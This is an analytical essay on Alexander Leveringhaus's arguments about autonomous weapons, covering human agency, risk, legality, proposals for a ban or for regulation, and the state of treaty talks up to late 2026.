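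In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus answers the challenge by arguing that even a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to press the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely after launch. He admits that an operator on the loop may have almost no chance to override the machine. In that case, he thinks autonomous weapons are less special than they seem and many accepted weapons are morally worse than people assume. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes a similar worry more pressing, arguing that when armies use some AI agents to combine data from many sources, the agents make human judgement ineffectual in that part of an attack. The person who presses the button may then have little basis for refusing to.

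A further difficulty is that launching the weapon is itself a human decision. Riesen (2022), in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that these machines extend human agency because they carry out judgements people made in advance about, for example, what counts as surrender. A programmer can refuse to launch, and he could even write some mercy into the instructions, for example by forbidding attacks on men who are washing. Leveringhaus insists that Tam makes the decision to kill, so he can hardly deny that Tam exercises agency.

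His best reply is that Tam decides about a category of people before he has seen any of them. Orwell did not follow a rule about trousers, and no programmer would have thought to write one. But the mortar crew cannot see such details either, and they cannot recall a shell. If it lands 30 seconds after they fire, they differ from Tam mostly in time and knowledge. A weapon that searches for targets for 30 days may kill people in circumstances that nobody considered at launch. One that searches a trench for ten minutes, while its operators watch the trench, takes away little more choice than the mortar does. The argument is therefore strong against long, unsupervised missions but quite weak against short ones.

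### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. As Sparrow summarises the argument, a robot can take greater risks to confirm a target because it does not need to protect its own life. It also feels no fear or anger, lacks some human biases, and may have better sensors and combine information faster. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that builds ethical limits into the weapon. He also compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, citing the conduct of American troops in Iraq, so a robot would not have to be perfect to be an improvement.

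Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three. That is a good reason to condemn the soldier, but it doesn't help much with the choice between two ways of fighting that will both kill civilians, where the choice can determine whether a third civilian dies.

Leveringhaus mostly doubts that the machines could do what Arkin hopes. Leveringhaus and Giacca accept that officers make mistakes, but they put the burden of proof on those who say that machines would make fewer. They imagine a scale on which a civilian counts for 1.5 units and a tank for two, so a machine may destroy the tank if doing so kills one civilian, but not if it kills two. If the tank's value then halves during the battle, even one civilian death is too many, and the machine would somehow have to detect the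 change. The deeper problem is that nobody has a reason for choosing 1.5. Riesen would reply that whether machines can reliably apply judgements that people have already made is an empirical question. That is fair, but until someone shows that they can, the burden of proof remains where Leveringhaus and Giacca put it.

In 2022 Leveringhaus added that machines will not replace soldiers like for like. If robots cannot tell combatants from civilians, armies will still use soldiers for most of the fighting among civilians, and those soldiers will be as capable of crimes as before. This limits how many lives Arkin's robots could save.

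However, these answers all drop the assumption that the machine identifies its targets perfectly. If we keep that assumption, Arkin's robots might save lives, which is the third challenge Leveringhaus raises. Since he doesn't claim that killing a combatant by machine violates anyone's rights or dignity, he cannot rule out giving up human agency if doing so saves enough lives. He falls back on requiring that the number of lives saved meet a high threshold, and that defenders of the weapons show that it does.

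It is hard to say how high the bar is. Suppose that human troops in a campaign would kill 40 civilians and spare ten enemy soldiers out of mercy, while machines would kill ten civilians and spare nobody. If everything else is equal, the machines save 30 civilians and kill ten more soldiers, so 20 fewer people die. To object, Leveringhaus has to value the chance to refuse for its own sake, beyond the lives it saves. He seems to do so in his 2017 post, where he says people should keep the opportunity to reconsider even though refusing is sometimes wrong, as when a hostage taker is about to kill a child. But he offers no way to weigh this opportunity against 20 lives. He could say that the weighing calls for judgement, as proportionality does, but a defender of the weapons could then reasonably judge that 20 lives outweigh the opportunity.

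Riesen adds two benefits that make the comparison harder. A robot has no life to lose, so it might disarm or capture an enemy whom a frightened soldier would shoot. The enemy could therefore fare better against a machine, even though it is incapable of mercy. Autonomous weapons would also spare young soldiers the guilt and trauma of killing, and here Riesen and Leveringhaus fundamentally disagree. Leveringhaus and Giacca describe taking a life as a choice that every soldier has to justify to his own conscience, and they suggest that if anyone must pull the trigger, it should therefore be a human. Riesen regards much of this burden as a harm that armies should reduce.

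### The freedom to disobey

The ability to disobey an order also allows soldiers to do terrible things. Staff Sergeant Bales was exercising human agency when he went on his rampage in Afghanistan. A machine that did only what its programmer lawfully instructed would not have done this. Skerker and colleagues similarly argue that although a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, it also cannot kill for the wrong ones.

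Leveringhaus can reply that some atrocities happen because soldiers obey. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and some of Lieutenant William Calley's men refused his orders to shoot. Machines under a commander like Calley would carry out such orders unless their designers had built in legal limits that he could not remove. So replacing soldiers with machines would prevent crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, but could make it easier for commanders to carry out crimes that depend on obedience. Which effect is larger would depend on the army. The freedom to disobey may well lead to more innocent deaths than it prevents in a disciplined army with lawful commanders, but under a murderous government it could be one of the few protections that civilians have.

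This reply makes the argument more practical than Leveringhaus's own version, which concerns sparing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. It also implies that civilians benefit from a soldier's ability to refuse, which matters because the loss of mercy towards combatants may not by itself outweigh saving many civilian lives.

### From resistance to a high bar

Leveringhaus has stated his conclusion with varying force. In the abstract of the 2016 article, he wrote that the replacement of human by artificial agency "should be resisted". In 2017 he described the need to preserve the chance to reconsider as a strong moral argument against developing and deploying weapons with automated kill chains. By 2022 he was saying that the argument cannot show such weapons to be categorically impermissible, and that its purpose is only to set a higher standard for justifying them.

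These statements are compatible, since one can resist something and still accept that a good enough reason would justify it. But the emphasis has changed, and the later wording fits the argument better. Leveringhaus begins by granting that the victim has no right to be spared, and it is hard to get from there to an absolute prohibition. Sparrow, and Skerker and his colleagues, reach stronger conclusions because they hold that the victim has a claim to respect, or to a human enemy, which Leveringhaus is unwilling to assert.

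## Machines that hunt tanks and submarines: risk, intervention and a ban

The argument from human agency assumes a machine that never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, which Leveringhaus does not expect armies to have soon. In his 2022 chapter he argues that machines cannot reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, so sending one to kill people would break the rules of *jus in bello*. Armies know this, and he thinks they may have little interest in building machines for that purpose. He expects them to want weapons for targets that are easier to recognise, such as an autonomous submarine that hunts other submarines, a stealth aircraft that destroys radar stations or a robot that destroys tanks.

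Weapons like these existed before the debate about them began. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine was moored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives into any enemy radar that switches on.

Tanks and submarines are easier for a machine to identify than soldiers are, but attacks on them still kill people. A tank usually has a crew of three or four, and a large submarine can carry more than 100. The argument from human agency therefore applies to these weapons too, since nobody is left who could decide to spare the crew of a crippled submarine. But Leveringhaus opposes them for other reasons. Governments could use them in secret, nobody may be able to switch them off after a war, and they may cause harm that nobody intended or foresaw.

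### Covert attacks

Critics often predict that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars. Leveringhaus replies that nobody can tell, just as nobody can tell whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without nuclear weapons. He adds that an increase in just wars would not necessarily be bad. He worries more about attacks too small to count as wars, like the American targeted killings of suspected terrorists. An autonomous aircraft in stealth mode could cross a border without radio contact and destroy a research laboratory, and the public would have little chance to question the decision.

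He concedes that special forces and remotely piloted drones raise the same problem, so autonomous weapons would only strengthen an existing trend. But an autonomous drone doesn't need the radio link that a remotely piloted one relies on, which the other side can detect or jam. That makes a secret attack easier to carry out and probably easier to deny.

In *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, Leveringhaus (2021) examines two proposals for protecting human rights without a full-scale war. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman defend assassinating tyrants, which drones might make easier, and Cécile Fabre defends interfering in a foreign election to keep out an extremist. Leveringhaus finds no decisive argument against either, but he doubts that they would work. Killing a leader would hardly have stopped the Rwandan genocide, in which neighbours killed one another, and deceiving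 voters could destroy what trust they still have in their institutions. Neither practice has rules comparable to *jus in bello*, and both need secrecy. The British House of Commons debated intervening in Syria in August 2013 and voted against it, but the government disclosed drone strikes on two British citizens there only after carrying them out. Leveringhaus would rather see states help others protect their elections, or use drones to document abuses.

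### Weapons that nobody can switch off

Leveringhaus fears that autonomous weapons, like landmines, could keep killing people long after the soldiers have gone home, while remaining much more combat-ready than mines. He asks how an operator could regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas, and says only that engineers may eventually find an answer.

The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines dealt with a simpler version of this problem. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them, and it forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after they miss. An autonomous submarine could have a similar limit, such as disarming itself unless it receives a fresh authorisation every 24 hours. If the two sides agreed on a ceasefire on day 10 of a 30-day patrol, the submarine would stay dangerous for at most one more day instead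 of 20. The problem therefore looks soluble, but navies have military reasons not to adopt such a limit. An enemy could disarm the submarine by blocking the signal, and a submarine that comes near the surface to listen is easier to find.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Just war theorists have written much about harm that attackers foresee but do not intend, such as the deaths of people living beside a munitions factory. Leveringhaus thinks they have neglected harm that is neither intended nor foreseen, although accidents and misdirected attacks kill many civilians. He considers the hypothesis that precision weapons have made armies more reckless, because commanders trust the technology and use it over crowded cities where accidents are bound to happen. Autonomous weapons add uncertainty about how the weapon itself will behave.

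Leveringhaus imagines an autonomous tank that runs over a civilian on the way to its target, and a submarine that mistakes a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He also imagines a robot that learns that children are threats after a child throws a rock at it. The robot's error is the most alarming but also the easiest to prevent, because an army can stop the software from learning once the weapon is in use. That would not prevent the submarine's error, because the submarine may have encountered something its designers never tested it on.

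Leveringhaus judges that deploying autonomous weapons is "with few exceptions, morally reckless". Recklessness means knowingly imposing an unreasonable risk. The people who launch an autonomous weapon know that it may go wrong, so they are reckless if the risk is unreasonable, and that depends largely on where they send it. Leveringhaus exempts "extremely remote environments", but he considers deployment reckless in the kinds of places where states have mostly fought over the past 25 years.

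An obvious reply is that soldiers are unpredictable too. Leveringhaus answers that machines are unlikely to do any better at present, and that a fully armed weapons system can do far more damage than a single soldier. He thinks this potential for damage settles the matter, but risk depends on how often things go wrong as well as how badly. Suppose a soldier wrongly kills one person in every 100 missions, while a machine makes one error in every 1,000 missions and kills five people each time. The soldier causes an average of 0.01 wrongful deaths per mission and the machine 0.005, so the machine is safer even though each of its errors kills more people.

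A better reason for caution is that every copy of a machine runs the same software. Unlike a soldier's misjudgement, which usually affects only his own actions, a software fault could make 500 robots commit the same error on the same day, before anyone has understood the first one.

The exemption for remote places may also cover one of Leveringhaus's main examples, a machine that hunts submarines. Far out in the ocean, it is unlikely to meet many civilians, but it is very hard to call back. A robot that hunts tanks near a town is easier to reach by radio but much more likely to kill bystanders. The strength of each objection therefore depends on the weapon and where it is used, and an army could choose a weapon and a setting that avoid most of them.

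### Riskless war and excessive risk

In his 2021 chapter on the future of armed conflict, Leveringhaus considers one account of modern war in which technology is making it more humane and another in which armies expose civilians to excessive risk. He expects autonomous weapons to strengthen the tendency to put civilians at risk, and future conflicts to resemble the "risk-transfer wars" of recent decades, in which armies kept their own soldiers safe at the expense of civilians.

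NATO's high-altitude bombing during the Kosovo war kept its pilots out of danger. Autonomous weapons go further by removing soldiers from danger altogether, but their unpredictability threatens people living in the area. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* similarly connects the appeal of such weapons for casualty-averse states with other ways of transferring risk, such as hiring private military companies.

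But removing the pilot from the aircraft can also protect civilians. A drone can stay over a target for hours, and Leveringhaus himself says in his paper on intervention that drone pilots understand the situation below them much better than the Kosovo crews did. Much of this benefit depends on the pilot, who can watch the screen and delay the attack until bystanders have left. An autonomous weapon has no pilot, either on board or operating it remotely, so there is good reason to expect it to resemble the Kosovo bombing more than a drone strike in its effect on civilians, at least until machines can judge a scene as well as a pilot can.

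War still carries risks for a state that keeps its soldiers safe. In 2013 Leveringhaus pointed out that the United States had greatly increased its drone attacks in Pakistan and Yemen but was anxious to stay out of the Syrian civil war. He asked why nobody was using drones to kill the Syrian president if they made it riskless to do so. He answered that Russia and China supported the Syrian government, and that the United States wanted to avoid both a power vacuum and years of nation-building. Leveringhaus and Giacca added that weaker enemies may respond to superior technology by attacking civilians, who are easier to hit than robots.

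These are good answers to the claim that robots will let states go to war whenever they like. But the drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen support the more modest claim that weapons that keep the attacker safe make small attacks more common against people who cannot retaliate. By 2022 Leveringhaus had a similar worry about covert force.

### Are the weapons lawful?

*Robo-Wars*, which Leveringhaus wrote with the international lawyer Gilles Giacca, distinguishes a weapon's nature from its use. An AK-47 is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots civilians with it uses it unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful by nature if it causes suffering that has no military purpose, as poison and blinding lasers do, or if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, which may be true of long-range missiles with very crude guidance.

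Leveringhaus and Giacca find that autonomous weapons are not unlawful on either ground. A bullet causes the same injury whether or not the weapon that fires it is autonomous, and in deserts, on the high seas or in outer space there may be no civilians to hit. An autonomous weapon that sprayed poison would be unlawful because of the poison, not because of its autonomy.

Even so, they find few lawful uses, because machines struggle with distinction and proportionality. They think missions in remote areas and fighting between machines might be lawful. They consider the weapons unsuited to civil wars, counter-insurgency and humanitarian emergencies, partly because soldiers there often have to act as police. Police may kill only as a last resort to protect life, whereas soldiers in combat may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. Civil unrest can quickly turn into combat, and someone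 would then have to switch the robot from one set of rules to the other. An army could keep it on the stricter police rules, or send it only where the rules of combat clearly apply.

International law also requires states to review new weapons before they adopt them, as Britain did with its Reaper drone. Leveringhaus and Giacca want states to repeat these reviews regularly. This is especially important for a weapon that learns, because it may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers approved it.

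### Existing law, a ban or a moratorium

Governments had three main proposals before them in 2014. Leveringhaus and Giacca saw something to be said for and against each.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Apply existing law more strictly | The law already requires reviews of new weapons and opposes illegal uses | Law alone does not deal with an arms race, terrorist responses or the growing gap between strong and weak states |
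| Ban autonomous weapons | Machines have few lawful uses at present, and ethics matters as well as law | Accepted automated systems might fall under the ban; some uses could be lawful; powerful states would refuse or demand exceptions |
| Halt development until the legal questions are settled, as the UN investigator Christof Heyns proposed in 2013 | It might appeal to both opponents and supporters | States that have invested heavily may refuse, and it is vague about what needs settling |

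Some objections to a ban are political. If powerful states refuse to give up weapons they have paid for, we should expect a ban to fail, but that does not make the ban wrong. The same states could also refuse the restrictions that Leveringhaus and Giacca prefer. Their objection about definitions is better. A ban would need exceptions for systems like Iron Dome, and states could use those exceptions to keep the new weapons too.

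Leveringhaus and Giacca recommend regulating robotic weapons case by case. States would specify where and for what purposes armies may use them, and would study the danger that an enemy could hack or reprogramme them. In their ethical assessment, though not in their final list of recommendations, they add that armies should not use autonomous weapons directly against humans, and should mostly deploy them where they are unlikely to encounter people.

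These conditions are strict, especially since, under the same paper's proposal, an operator must be able to override the robot at any stage. That requires a working communications link, which a submarine in deep water or a stealth aircraft keeping radio silence may not have. The 2014 policy would therefore rule out some of the machines that Leveringhaus thought realistic in 2022, along with most of the weapons that campaigners want to ban. He and the campaigners disagree less about which weapons are acceptable than about whether to start from a general prohibition.

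### Leveringhaus's position on a ban

In these writings Leveringhaus neither endorses a ban nor permanently rules one out. In 2013 he wrote that a blanket ban, "at first sight, is unjustified", because some machines would attack only targets with a clear signature, such as radar stations. A year later he and Giacca rejected both blanket approval and blanket condemnation. In the Oxford Martin School's *Robotic weapons* (2014), which announced their paper, he described robotic weapons as "here to stay" and called for regulation to catch up with them. In 2022 he argued that moral repugnance does not by itself justify a legal prohibition, and that the main ethical arguments fail to show that the weapons are repugnant, but he left open whether the law should prohibit them.

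Leveringhaus was responding to António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who said in 2019 that machines able to take lives without human involvement were morally repugnant and that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus points out that such a ban may cover only machines sent to kill people. If so, it would leave out the weapons he expects armies to build, and the unintended deaths that trouble him more than intended ones.

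But something can deserve a ban without being repugnant. Many countries forbid drunk driving because it is dangerous, even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines, to which Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons. If nearly every deployment of autonomous weapons is reckless, that is a much better reason to ban them than disgust, and he does not explain why it would be insufficient. He could reply that the weapons may become safer and that a ban would also forbid the few uses that are already safe. A treaty could require periodic review in case the weapons improve. Giving up some safe uses would be a real loss, but a small one if they are as rare as he thinks.

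Simpson and Müller prefer regulation, under which each weapon must meet a standard of reliability. Leveringhaus could accept this in principle, since his main complaint in 2022 is that the weapons will not be safe enough for the foreseeable future. But a robot's reliability at finding tanks in a desert is little evidence of how it would behave in a town, so regulators would need to test it separately for each setting. Simpson and Müller's approach would then closely resemble the case-by-case regulation in *Robo-Wars*.

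Many campaigners and some states ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular partly because it is vague, and a government could claim that programming a weapon counts as enough control. Leveringhaus's 2022 conclusion is more definite. He objects to deploying an unpredictable weapon unless humans continue to oversee it and an operator can quickly take control. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict where and for how long armies may use the rest. This is close to what Leveringhaus and Giacca recommended, except that the ICRC wants the rules to be legally binding.

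Operator control does not address his worry about secrecy, since an operator may fully control an attack that no parliament knows about. Lucy Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) is more relevant because it extends the demand for meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance.

### Weapons and treaty talks up to late 2026

Leveringhaus's expectation that armies would have little interest in machines that target people has not held up well. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone autonomously. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence, which is not a neutral source, described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select its own targets.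 The Russian and Ukrainian armies also use drones whose software completes the attack after jamming cuts the radio link. An operator has usually picked the target by then, so on Leveringhaus's definition these drones are closer to guided missiles than to autonomous weapons.

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack without human control, even where the legality is doubtful. This is evidence against Leveringhaus's prediction about what armies would want, but it makes his warnings about recklessness more urgent. It also makes the argument from human agency more practical than he supposed in 2022, when he treated machines programmed to kill people as an idealised case. He doubted in 2013, and still in 2022, that machines can tell combatants from civilians. AI has improved greatly since then, and only tests under realistic combat conditions could show whether his doubts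 are still justified.

His prediction that powerful states would resist a ban has proved more accurate. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument on these weapons (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). A few days before the meeting, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During the meeting, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

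Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, with the United States among the opponents. They did agree to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while campaigners called it disappointing.

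Hadfield and Leveringhaus (2023), in *Autonomous weaponry and IR theory*, use realist, liberal and constructivist theories of international relations to ask how these weapons affect states' ability and willingness to cooperate. The American position fits the realist view that a leading military power will not readily give up an advantage. States that want a binding treaty could still write one without the United States, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, which probably include some of those most likely to build the weapons. An agreement that those countries also accepted would probably be weaker, but it could still require, for example, an operator who can override the machine, which Leveringhaus has wanted since 2014.
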